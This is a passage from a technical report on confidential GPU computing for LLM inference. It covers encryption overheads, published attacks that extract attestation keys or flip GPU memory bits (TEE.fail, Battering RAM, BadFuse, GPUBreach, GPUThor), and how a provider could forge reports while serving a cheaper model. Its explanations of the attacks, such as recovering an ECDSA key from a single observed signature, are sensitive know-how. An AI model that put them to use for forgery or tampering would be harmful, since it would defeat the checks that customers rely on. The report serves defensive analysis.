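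Technical standards could add more detail, but they are late, and the recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give the delay as one reason for the changes. Unless a standard requires signed receipts, the hospital will have to ask for them in its contract. It should also ask the provider to keep the receipts for longer than six months, because the complaint about the October summary could have come a year later.

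## What the protection costs in speed and capacity

A GPU in confidential mode computes almost as fast as it normally does, but it transfers data more slowly because everything it exchanges with the CPU and other GPUs must be encrypted. Published overheads range from about 1% to 63%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the serving software and the type of request.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* has the most detailed measurements, taken on a server with eight Nvidia B200s under Intel TDX. Asad and Grunseid, who wrote it, work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing services and so benefits from a low measured overhead. Their method is careful, though. They ran each test on the same machine, disks and GPUs, once with the protection on and once with it off. They also restarted the machine between runs, because an earlier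 test without restarts had shown a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%.

### A fixed charge for every job

To produce a token, the processor sends the GPU a long series of jobs, such as multiplying two matrices. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one job took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command has to cross an encrypted channel. The extra 12 microseconds or so is the same for large and small jobs.

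They tested a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM on one B200, with eight requests running together. The unprotected server produced 1,772 tokens per second. Each step yields one token for each of the eight requests, so a step took 4.51 milliseconds. With about 185 submissions per step, the protected server needs

$$4.51 \text{ ms} + 185 \times 12.3\ \mu\text{s} \approx 4.51 \text{ ms} + 2.28 \text{ ms} = 6.79 \text{ ms}.$$

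That matches the measured 1,179 tokens per second. The step takes 50% longer, which cuts throughput by a third. Studies of confidential GPUs may report either the increase in time or the loss of throughput, so their headline figures aren't always comparable.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper doesn't show a separate count of the pieces into which vLLM splits a step. It gets 185 by dividing the measured delay by the time per submission, and says this equals the number of pieces.

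The overhead applies once per step, so it matters less when more requests share a step. Asad and Grunseid project that the same 2.28 milliseconds would add only about 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service.

A better remedy is to submit fewer jobs by using a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU jobs that the processor can replay with one command. The researchers' small test program, which imitates a language model, submits 181 jobs per step.

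| How the program submits a step | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job at a time | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 141% |
| As a single CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 4% |

The GPU does the same calculations either way, but with the graph only one command has to cross the encrypted channel. In the first row, 181 delays of 12 microseconds account for only about 2.2 of the extra 3.7 milliseconds, so 12 microseconds is a minimum. On a server with all eight GPUs in confidential mode, each delay rose to about 31 microseconds.

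vLLM was already using CUDA graphs in the 9-billion-parameter test. It breaks the recording at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another), and that leaves the 185 submissions.

### Waiting for the last token

The largest losses on a single GPU come instead from scheduling delays. An inference engine normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the encrypted staging buffer, and the engine's scheduler has to wait for it. In a test of SGLang, another open-source engine, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and throughput fell by 39%.

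Asad and Grunseid patched SGLang to hand the copying to a separate worker, so the scheduler can continue. A patched server running a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% with up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

The patched test used a much larger model, which takes longer to compute each step, so the patch may explain only part of the difference between 39% and 1%. But the paper reports that on a single GPU the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. The hospital's model is about the same size as the one in the patched test, although the test model was quantized.

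Yin and Wang profiled vLLM on a B300 and attribute nearly all the lost time to a different operation, small copies to the GPU. There were 1,138 of them, and each took 1.39 milliseconds instead of 0.03. The protection had cut throughput from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens per second, and they raised it to 4,104 by turning off vLLM's overlapped scheduling, which takes one setting. The same change slows vLLM when the protection is off, but an operator who turns the protection on and keeps the default gets the lower throughput.

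The two teams agree that the GPU's calculations don't cause the loss and that software changes recover most of it. They disagree on how much of the loss comes from commands and how much from small copies. Most of the B300 results come from single runs because Yin and Wang had the machine for a limited time.

### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

Encrypting the NVLink traffic between Blackwell GPUs also slows it down. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at about 10% for the group exchanges that inference engines use, but the speeds they list imply somewhat more. The rate fell from 185 to 156 GB per second (16%) when four GPUs added up their results, and from 149 to 130 GB per second (13%) when each sent data to all the others. Very short messages took about four times as long.

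Their account of the total cost therefore has two parts, which can be written roughly as

$$T_{protected} \approx T + n \times 12\ \mu\text{s} + k \times T_{exchange}$$

where $T$ is the normal step time, $n$ the number of submissions, $T_{exchange}$ the part of the step spent waiting for exchanges between GPUs, and $k$ the extra time that encryption adds to them, between about 0.1 and 0.2. Better software can shrink $n$ almost to nothing. It can't change $k$, but the provider can reduce $T_{exchange}$ by splitting the model differently. A server that spent 15% of each step on exchanges would lose up to 3%.

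The main results for the B200s, with their conditions, are as follows.

| Work | Conditions | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, unpatched software | 8-billion-parameter model, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% less throughput |
| One GPU, patched software | 72-billion-parameter model, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, patched | 229-billion-parameter model, 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 1.5% |
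| Eight GPUs, patched | The same | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, short answers | The same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 16-bit arithmetic | 10 to 13% |

A four-GPU setup loses less performance than an eight-GPU one because fewer GPUs take part in each exchange. It also delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput, so for this model the other four GPUs added little throughput while increasing encrypted traffic.

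Encryption slows short answers proportionally more because they spread the delay from processing the prompt over fewer tokens. The model processes all 1,024 prompt tokens at once, and the GPUs exchange results for every one of them before the first word appears. This exchange takes a lot of bandwidth, so encryption slows it down. Afterwards, the GPUs exchange results for only one token per request at each step, so encryption adds little delay.

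The percentages for single runs are accurate only to within a couple of percentage points. The setting with 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out lost 4.8% in one series and 1.1% in another. The 3% in the table is more reliable because it comes from two sessions of five runs in each mode, which gave 3.6% and 2.8%.

The hospital sends long records and wants short summaries, a workload that protection slows noticeably when it runs on several GPUs. In a test with 256-token answers on four GPUs, the loss for a model whose attention layers were split across pairs of GPUs grew from 9.0% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with about 32,000. A second model, whose attention layers weren't split, lost 11.1% at the shorter length and only 1.9% at the longer one. A single B200, with 183 GB of usable memory, would avoid this multi-GPU loss.

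### Why other studies report different figures

Nvidia advertises performance of "up to 98%" of the unprotected level, which is close to the best case in its own table. For a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s, protection reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%, with a median of 3.5%, and only two of the 14 settings lost 2% or less. Nvidia used patched versions of its software, so a provider with a standard installation should expect larger losses. The table omits the delay before the first token, which includes the phase in which GPUs exchange the most data, although Nvidia says it measured that delay.

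*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study by ETH Zurich researchers, reports losses of 4.4 to 7.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model on an older H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. The losses shrank as batches and prompts grew. The researchers also ran models on Intel processors without a GPU, where TDX reduced throughput by under 10% and increased delay by under 20% on a single processor. Intel provided funding and hardware, so the study isn't wholly independent either.

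Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, got worse results from the same generation of GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one, but these are percentages of the protected server's lower throughput. As percentages of the normal server's throughput, the losses are about 15% and 17%.

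The reported increases in delay, of 21 to 28%, are harder to use. The smaller model received ten requests per second, but the same kind of server never completed more than 1.54 per second in another test. Even without protection, the average wait for a first token was about 280 seconds, so the requests were probably queued.

The other test is more useful for planning capacity. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the protected server reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected server kept improving until it reached 1.01 at 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without. Testing only under light load would not have revealed this gap. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 15 to 25% spare capacity and then testing with real traffic.

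The highest figures come from Schambach and colleagues, who report a throughput overhead of 63%, falling to 35% with larger batches. They used an H200 and an 8-billion-parameter model with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. A small model with short texts gives the GPU little to calculate, so the fixed overhead takes up more of each step.

A faster GPU also increases the relative overhead. If communication adds 3 milliseconds to a 30-millisecond step, the overhead is 10%, but on a GPU that calculates twice as fast, the same 3 milliseconds adds 20%. Yin and Wang saw this with two Blackwell models. Nearly the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, although the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. Under a lighter load of about 1.2 requests per second, a B300 lost only 1.1%, because the GPU was idle much of the time.

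All the Blackwell tests used Intel processors. The H100 in the ETH Zurich study was attached to an AMD processor, but that result doesn't show how much AMD's protection would reduce performance with a newer GPU.

### What this means for the bill

If protected and unprotected servers rent for the same price, the extra rental cost comes from the additional servers needed to make up for lost throughput. A provider with 40 servers would need 42 to offset a 3% loss, 47 for 14.4% and 66 for 39%. For most providers, installing the right patches will matter more than their choice of confidential GPU.

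Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of producing a million tokens on a confidential H100 and on Intel processors with TDX, using Google's prices for spare machines. For a 7-billion-parameter model and small batches, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much because it was partly idle. At 128 requests per batch, the costs were equal. Longer prompts also favoured the GPU. At a batch size of four, doubling the prompt length turned the processors' 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

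Processors alone therefore suit small models with light traffic, but they wouldn't suit the hospital. A 70-billion-parameter model didn't fit in the memory attached to one processor. When it was spread over two, it missed the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per word, which is about as fast as people read.

The protection doesn't raise power draw, and on a well-configured server it doesn't raise energy per token. Asad and Grunseid state more broadly that it doesn't raise energy use, but in their unpatched test each token took about 29% more energy, by their figures. The GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687 because it spent more time waiting, but it produced far fewer tokens. The protection also reserves 700 MB of GPU memory, which is negligible on a B200.

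### Loading and starting a model

The weights cross the encrypted connection once, when the server loads them. The B200 paper gives two speeds for this transfer, about 10 GB per second in a test of transfer sizes and 3.5 in a later passage, and doesn't explain the difference. Without protection, the speed is 51.6 GB per second. Transferring the hospital's 140 GB would take 14 or 40 seconds instead of about 3, plus the time to read the files from disk and check them. Yin and Wang measured 11.3 GB per second on a B300, which supports the 10 GB figure.

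Loading software can waste much more time than that. On the protected B300, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model, while Yin and Wang's loader, redesigned for confidential mode, took 8.4 seconds. They describe this as a 34-fold slowdown caused by the encrypted path, but both runs had the protection on, so the difference measures how much the better loader helps. Without an unprotected run, we can't tell how much of the 287 seconds the protection caused.

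The protection slows model loading, which matters little for a server that loads its model once and runs for weeks but adds a delay each time a provider switches models on the same GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) examined frequent model switching on H100s and, according to Wang and colleagues' summary, found that unprotected GPUs swapped models faster and had higher throughput.

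Attestation adds little delay. Schambach and colleagues timed 100 combined checks of a processor and GPU, which took 1.16 seconds each on average. Checks in production would take longer, because they ran the verifier on the same machine, stored Intel's certificates in advance and skipped some checks that their pre-production hardware couldn't pass. On a B300 server, assigning a group of GPUs to a customer took another 10 to 20 seconds. None of these studies timed a complete start, from launching the CVM to the first answer, so a provider that adds servers during busy hours has to measure that itself.

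### Lost tools and models on several machines

Confidential mode disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a server is slow. Nvidia disables its profiler's recording of GPU activity to limit timing side channels, and the usual GPU timers can return negative durations. Unreliable timers can also reduce speed, because some software times several versions of a calculation at start-up and keeps the fastest. It may keep a slow one if the timings are wrong, so the patches use a different clock. Engineers can still profile the processor's side and measure overall throughput. To time individual submissions, Asad and Grunseid had to switch on the GPU's debug mode, which slowed the server further, so they took their throughput figures from separate runs.

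The least explored slowdown affects services that run one model across several machines. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its machine's CPU, across the network to the other machine's CPU, and then to the second GPU, with encryption along the way. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which this detour limited transfers between machines with H100s to 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second normally.

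The same restriction affects services that read prompts on one machine and write answers on another, as some large providers do to use their GPUs more efficiently. The first machine has to send its intermediate results for the whole prompt to the second before the answer can continue. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be difficult in confidential mode but didn't measure it, and none of the other studies gives a figure for a complete service of this kind.

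## How the hardware guarantee has been broken

Every attestation report depends on a key that only the chip should hold. Since October 2025, researchers have taken such keys from Intel processors with a home-made device and from AMD processors with software alone. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a server that has no protection. Other researchers have changed bits in a GPU's memory without taking any keys, and an attestation report wouldn't show the damage.

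### TEE.fail: a device on the memory bus

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked servers through DDR5, the type of memory in current machines. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. They spent under $1,000 and used second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier study had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000, and projects that rely on TEEs had often cited the equipment's price as a reason not to worry.

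The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which an operator already has. The interposer watches only one memory channel, but the operating system can route the data the attacker wants through it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes.

The traffic is encrypted deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can't decrypt it but can see when a value repeats, which is enough to steal a signing key.

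Intel's attestation uses a common type of signature called ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number $k$ each time. To save work, the signing program first fills a table with precomputed values, then looks up one entry for each small piece of $k$. Suppose it handles 4 bits at a time. The table then has 16 entries, and a 256-bit $k$ takes 64 lookups. An attacker who recorded the 16 ciphertexts as the program wrote them can match each lookup to an entry, and each match reveals 4 bits of $k$. The private key $d$ then follows from a single signature $(r, s)$ on a message with digest $h$:

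$$d = r^{-1}(s k - h) \bmod n$$

where $n$ is a public constant. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation.

Intel's older TEE for PCs used encryption without this weakness, but it protected only 512 MB of memory. Servers have to protect up to 1 TB, so Intel changed the encryption, which Chuang and colleagues call a step back. Intel told them that a microcode update can't change the encryption in existing processors.

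### What a stolen Intel key is worth

Each Intel processor has a certification key that Intel vouches for. This key signs a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Someone who steals the certification key can create their own second key and use it to forge any report, on any computer. The researchers took the certification key from a machine that Intel rated fully up to date, so even a verifier that requires recent firmware would accept the forgeries.

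The hospital's provider would need to do this only once, on one server. It could then run the 8-bit model on ordinary machines and sign a report for each, containing the approved measurement, the hospital's nonce and that machine's encryption key. The hospital's client would find a valid signature, a matching digest for the 16-bit weights and a correctly bound connection. The provider could sign inference receipts the same way. If the 8-bit model needs one H100 where the 16-bit one needs two, the provider would soon recover the cost of the interposer.

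Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running containers under TDX. They ran a language model's front end without any TEE, and it still passed both Intel's and Nvidia's attestation. They didn't have to break the GPU, because they could present a report from a GPU in a different computer, and nothing in that report tied it to a particular CVM.

The result for AMD is narrower because the researchers don't claim to have taken AMD's attestation key, which the separate Secure Processor holds. They did extract a signing key from a program inside a CVM on Zen 5, AMD's latest server generation at the time. Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, didn't prevent this because the interposer doesn't go through the hypervisor.

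An operator may not need AMD's key, though. If the operator steals the key that the CVM uses to identify itself to clients, the relay attack works again, even though the report is bound to that key. With a stolen receipt key, the operator could sign summaries that the CVM never wrote.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two 2025 attacks that preceded TEE.fail also used interposers, but on older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that the difference matters because Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent with Ciphertext Hiding run on DDR5 machines. Until TEE.fail, a provider could therefore describe bus attacks as a problem for older hardware.

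WireTap recorded memory traffic, as TEE.fail did, and broke SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs, on DDR4 servers. It didn't attack TDX directly, but Intel's signing chain for TDX reports also runs inside SGX. TEE.fail later broke that chain on newer machines.

Battering RAM interferes with memory as well as observing it. Shen and Qin trace it to an earlier attack, BadRAM, in which a memory module reports twice its real capacity, so that two addresses map to the same physical location. An attacker can use one address to access protected data stored under the other. AMD responded by adding a firmware check for duplicate addresses at start-up, and according to Asad and colleagues, the attestation report shows whether the check has finished. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during start-up and creates duplicate addresses only afterwards, so the check doesn't detect them.

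This lets the host replay an old copy of a page. AMD's Reverse Map Table should prevent replay, but it doesn't record that two addresses share one location. For a served model, replay could restore an old setting or an old part of a prompt. The attacker couldn't use it to insert weights of their choice, because they have no ciphertext for data the CVM never stored there.

Shen and Qin call Battering RAM's interposer low-cost. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) says that attacks on the memory bus, including TEE.fail, cost at most $1,000.

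### When the operator is the suspect

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. According to SecurityWeek, Intel also treats the attack as out of scope, and both companies had responded the same way to WireTap and Battering RAM.

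The AMD notice accurately describes the damage as a loss of confidentiality, but when the leaked secret is a signing key, integrity is lost too.

Whether the exclusion matters to a customer depends on who owns the machines. A provider that owns its servers can open them at any time. If the hospital suspects that provider of serving a cheaper model, AMD and Intel's exclusion means it must still trust the provider not to tamper with the hardware. Networks that let anyone contribute a machine are in a worse position, since a stranger only needs to present a valid report to join. For example, 0G's signed answers come from independently owned machines with Intel TDX, so each machine's owner has the physical access that TEE.fail requires.

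Renting from a large cloud company keeps the provider's staff away from the hardware that serves the hospital, but the provider could still forge Intel reports. It could buy one suitable Intel server, extract its key in an office and use that key to forge reports for ordinary machines rented anywhere. A standard report identifies the kind of processor and the software but not the building where the machine is located. The AMD attack is less portable because the attacker has to monitor the same machine that runs the CVM holding the key.

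### Has Nvidia tied its reports to one machine?

The borrowed GPU report was a separate weakness, and several companies have since published ways to check the processor and the GPU together.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that makes the link on the processor's side. Software in the CVM collects the GPU's report and places it in the data field of the Intel report, presumably as a digest, since the field holds only 64 bytes. Intel's signature then covers both. Intel's verification service can also check a CVM and its H100 or B200 GPUs together (Intel, 2026). Under the *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft standard with authors from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, a customer should release secrets only after a verifier has established that all the parts are bound together.

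These documents describe how to package and check the evidence. None describes a new GPU report that includes the identity of the CVM the GPU serves, so they don't show that Nvidia has changed what its GPUs sign. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* still describes the driver inside the CVM as the root of trust for GPU attestation, because the driver sets up the secure session with the GPU.

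That arrangement works only if the Intel report is genuine. A genuine report shows that the CVM runs the approved driver, which accepts only the GPU at the other end of its session. An attacker who forges the Intel report can put any GPU's report in the data field, which defeats the arrangement completely.

A GPU report that named its CVM would stop a provider from borrowing a report. It still wouldn't identify the model if the provider had a stolen Intel key, because the provider could run the inference engine on an unprotected processor, load the 8-bit weights there and send them to a genuine GPU.

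### The software-only attack on AMD's Milan

AMD's versioned keys are supposed to stop old firmware from signing as if it were new, and they depend on a root seed that is meant never to leave the chip. Shen and Qin extracted that seed from Milan, the EPYC 7003 series, without physical access or special equipment, and published working code. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite the flash memory that stores the server's firmware, which an operator can do remotely through the server's management controller.

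The attack has two parts. The first, MilanLaunchy, reinstalls old firmware and uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 to run the attacker's code on the Secure Processor. Nobody had previously shown that the flaw could be exploited in practice, and AMD's original notice gave few details.

The second part, BadFuse, targets the seed. The chip stores it in fuses, tiny switches that the manufacturer sets permanently. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses but not from changing them. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. One makes the chip accept the attacker's signing key, so it will start malicious firmware with a high version number. The other recovers the seed bit by bit by changing a fuse and checking whether the chip's derived key changes.

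Someone who holds the root seed can compute the key for any firmware version, so the one-way chain no longer protects against them. AMD's service will supply a genuine certificate for the newest version's key, so they can forge a report that passes even if the hospital accepts only the newest firmware.

After that, the forger doesn't need a CVM. A provider could buy one used Milan server, extract its seed and sign reports for machines that have no TEE. As with the stolen Intel key, every later check would compare digests that the provider had chosen.

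The researchers tested one processor, the EPYC 7413, and claim the result for Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They haven't shown it on the later Genoa or Turin processors. An older attack by Buhren and colleagues had recovered the same kind of secret from AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 3 chips, which include Milan, by disturbing their power supply. That attack required opening the machine, so AMD could exclude it as physical. The new attack falls inside AMD's stated threat model, which assumes that the host's software is hostile.

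### What AMD answered

AMD answered the two parts separately. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, AMD calls the first a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says it isn't possible on modern firmware. The notice also covers some Threadripper PRO workstation chips, for which AMD recommends protecting the flash memory from unauthorised changes.

AMD wrote to the researchers in April that an internal expert saw no need to act on BadFuse. An attacker would first need MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

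This makes sense for a company that wants to protect its own servers, since it can install the newer firmware and keep intruders away from the flash. It doesn't help a customer who distrusts the operator. Shen and Qin point out that the chip's permanent start-up code doesn't prevent a return to old firmware, so a dishonest operator can reinstall the vulnerable version. BadFuse defeats the versioned keys that AMD designed for that situation.

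A hospital can protect itself by refusing every report from a Milan processor, but its provider would then have to use newer AMD servers or Intel ones. Refusing Milan may be harder if the report is signed with a cloud company's enrolled key, which hides the chip's identity. Shen and Qin say the chip's own key protects the enrolled key during delivery, so an attacker with the seed could presumably obtain the enrolled key too.

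### Flaws that updates can fix

Researchers have found several other software attacks on SEV-SNP, and AMD has been able to fix the flaws they exploit. Some break integrity directly. RMPocalypse lets a hostile hypervisor tamper with the Reverse Map Table while the machine is setting it up, before the ownership checks are reliable. CacheWarp makes a CVM lose some of its recent memory writes and continue with old values. StackWarp can redirect a running program.

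An attack like CacheWarp or StackWarp could change an answer while the server kept producing correct reports. Shen and Qin say AMD issued firmware and microcode updates for this group of attacks and raised the version numbers. A verifier that requires a suitable minimum version will therefore reject unpatched machines, as long as nobody has the chip's root seed.

AMD also sometimes fixes problems that it considers outside its threat model. In late 2025, it released updates for processors from Milan to Turin to address one such attack, described in its notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. According to the notice, each product has a flag that shows the protection is in place, and the Milan update didn't change the bootloader's version number. A verifier that checked only the bootloader version might therefore miss the Milan update, so it should check the flag as well.

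### Changing the weights after they load

Even if the keys are safe and the hospital's server loads the correct 16-bit weights, those weights then sit unencrypted in GPU memory for weeks, where dm-verity no longer checks them.

Rowhammer is a way to change memory without writing to it. A program reads one row of memory cells so often that electrical charge leaks in the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The harm depends on which bit flips. In a weight of 0.5 stored in a standard 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit gives about 0.5005, which is harmless, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives 32,768, which is disastrous because it dominates every calculation that uses the weight.

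*GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, was the first demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. It reported accuracy losses of up to 80% in image-recognition models. Language models may react differently, so the figure doesn't predict the effect on the hospital's summaries. The paper also cites earlier work in which well-chosen bit flips put a backdoor into a model.

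The GPUHammer project's website reports bit flips on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, but none on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, which is a server GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Every flip affected a single bit, so error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to detect and repair small errors, could fix it. Nvidia advised turning ECC on.

GPUBreach followed in April 2026 and used the same kind of bit flip to do much more. It corrupts the page tables, which tell the GPU where each program's data is, so that an ordinary program gains access to all of the GPU's memory, including other programs' data. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption (U. of Toronto)* (2026), the program can then use bugs in Nvidia's driver to take over the host. The IOMMU normally restricts which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach,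 but the attack works even with it switched on. Someone with that access could overwrite the weights with whatever they wanted, instead of relying on a lucky flip, and the digests in the attestation report would stay the same.

CyberInsider reports that the researchers told Nvidia about the attack in November 2025, that Google paid them a reward, and that Nvidia said it might update its existing advice. The Hacker News (2026) lists two related attacks from the same period, GDDRHammer and GeForge.

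Turning on ECC stopped both GPUHammer and GPUBreach, but it does not stop GPUThor, the strongest version, which the Toronto team published in August 2026. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack produces between 500 and 23,500 times as many bit flips as the earlier ones and takes over a computer with ECC on, using any of four workstation cards with GDDR6. The researchers counted 387 errors that were detected but not corrected, and two that ECC "repaired" to a wrong value, which is the worst kind of error for a served model because it leaves no trace.

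Nvidia's notice of 21 August recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring error counts and restricting untrusted programs. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium that passed the notice on to its members, adds that the attack has no CVE number. The researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware. They planned to release their code on 15 November 2026.

### Why this doesn't transfer directly to confidential GPUs

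None of these experiments changed a model on a GPU in confidential mode. The H100 and B200 use HBM, and the RTX Pro 6000, which also has a confidential mode, uses GDDR7. The Toronto team found no bit flips on any card they tested with either type of memory. A negative result from a few cards is weak evidence, since ECC stopped the same team's first attack but not its third. The Next Web mentions a report that GPUThor's takeover might still work on the A100, which has the same class of error correction, and says that Nvidia hasn't settled the question. The A100 has no confidential mode, but it uses HBM, as the H100 and B200 do.

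A second obstacle is that Rowhammer requires a program running on the same GPU as the victim. On a time-shared card, another customer can run that program. A confidential GPU belongs to one CVM, and its firewall keeps the host out of protected memory, so the attacker would first have to get a program into the hospital's own serving image. An attacker who did that through a flaw in the serving software could probably change the answers more easily by other means.

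A provider trying to save money gains nothing from Rowhammer, because a damaged model costs as much to run as an intact one. The danger comes from an intruder or a malicious administrator. If someone found a way to flip bits in an H100, its memory would be less protected than a processor's. AMD's memory encryption turns a flipped bit into garbage, but the GPU stores values unencrypted, so flipping one bit would change a single weight.

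### What each reply asks the customer to trust

TEEs were meant to reduce the number of parties a customer has to trust, but each available response to these attacks requires the customer to trust at least one of the excluded parties again.

| Reply | What it stops | Whom the customer has to trust again |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware updates and a minimum version | Known software flaws, on chips whose root seed is still secret | The chip maker, to find and fix flaws in time |
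| Revocation | Reports signed with a key that somebody knows is stolen | The chip maker, to cancel it, and whoever finds the theft, to report it |
| Physical security | Interposers in the guarded building | The building's owner and staff |
| A list of approved processors | Keys taken from any processor that isn't on the list | Whoever inspected the machines and maintains the list |
| Proof of Cloud | A service that really runs outside the named cloud | The cloud company that certifies its machines |

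Revocation is weak against a careful forger because a forged report has a valid certificate for a real chip and looks genuine. The chip maker might notice if one processor seemed to be producing reports from forty servers at once, but only if somebody collected the reports from all of them, and a provider could make the pattern harder to spot by stealing several keys. Revoking every certificate for an affected generation of chips would work, but it would also shut out all the honest owners.

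Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects started checking the location or identity of their processors after TEE.fail. Intel's reports contain a number unique to each processor, which can be used in a list of approved processors. With such a list, a verifier checks whether somebody has vouched for the room where the chip is, instead of making the usual check for whether a key is known to be stolen.

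Proof of Cloud tries to do this with a second signature. Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at the Ethereum company Flashbots, use the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps its own record of how a machine started. The cloud company, not Intel, certifies the TPM's key. A check works roughly like this.

1. The CVM starts on a machine in the cloud company's data centre. Intel's hardware measures the start-up, and so does a TPM, usually a virtual one that the cloud provides for each virtual machine.
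2. Software in the CVM collects a signed statement from each.
3. The verifier follows one signature to Intel and the other to the cloud company.
4. It compares the measurements that should appear in both, such as those of the kernel and its start-up settings. If they differ, the two statements describe different machines, and the verifier refuses them.

Matching the firmware alone wouldn't be enough, because thousands of machines start with the same firmware, so the design also relies on the later measurements. The researchers formally prove that it resists relays, including attacks that mix genuine statements from different machines.

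The check is harder when the provider rents a whole physical machine and runs its own hypervisor, because a dishonest hypervisor could falsify the virtual TPM. To prevent this, another Intel feature records a measurement of the hypervisor in the machine's physical TPM, and the virtual TPM's key works only if that measurement matches the expected value. Rezabek and colleagues built this version on Google Cloud and describe its overhead as practical.

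With Proof of Cloud, the provider from the earlier example could still steal a key from an Intel server in its office, but it would also need a matching statement from a cloud machine that had started the approved software. The design is meant to stop the provider from attaching that statement to a server elsewhere. Apple follows similar reasoning when it requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for its servers at Google.

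The cloud company becomes a trusted party. Rezabek and colleagues assume that it would lose more in reputation and future business by attacking its own machines than it could gain. That is plausible for a large company with many customers. Relying on the cloud company helps the hospital when the model provider is a separate business. If the hospital buys its model from the cloud company, that company would be certifying its own building. An employee with access to the racks might also weigh the risks differently than the company does.

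The prototype works only with Intel TDX. SEV-SNP measures a CVM at launch and has no registers for later measurements, so most of the comparison in step 4 can't be done on an AMD machine. The prototype also doesn't suit clouds that add a layer of their own software between the hypervisor and the customer's system, because the two sets of measurements then cover different things. A provider that runs its own servers has no outside company to certify them, so the hospital would have to send an inspector or find a way to test the model that doesn't depend on the hardware.

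## Checking the model without trusting the hardware

A provider with a stolen attestation key can sign a report that lists the 16-bit weights while serving an 8-bit model, but it can't make the 8-bit model compute the same probabilities. A customer can therefore look for signs of the substitution in the answers. Other checks involve rerunning the model on a trusted machine, inspecting files inside the server, or asking for a mathematical proof of the computation. None of these checks requires trusting Intel, AMD or Nvidia.

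### Tests on the returned text

The simplest test is to ask the service which model it is running. Cai and colleagues found that such questions do not reveal a model's size or number format. Training does not teach a model how a provider will later store its weights, and the provider can put any model name in the system prompt.

They also trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by original models from text generated by their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The classifier that Lin and colleagues tried on commercial gateways had an easier task, because it only had to tell different models apart.

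A statistical test can add up differences that are too small to see in one answer. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two collections of text using a kernel $k$, a score for how similar two texts are. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the promised model, and $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the service, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)].$$

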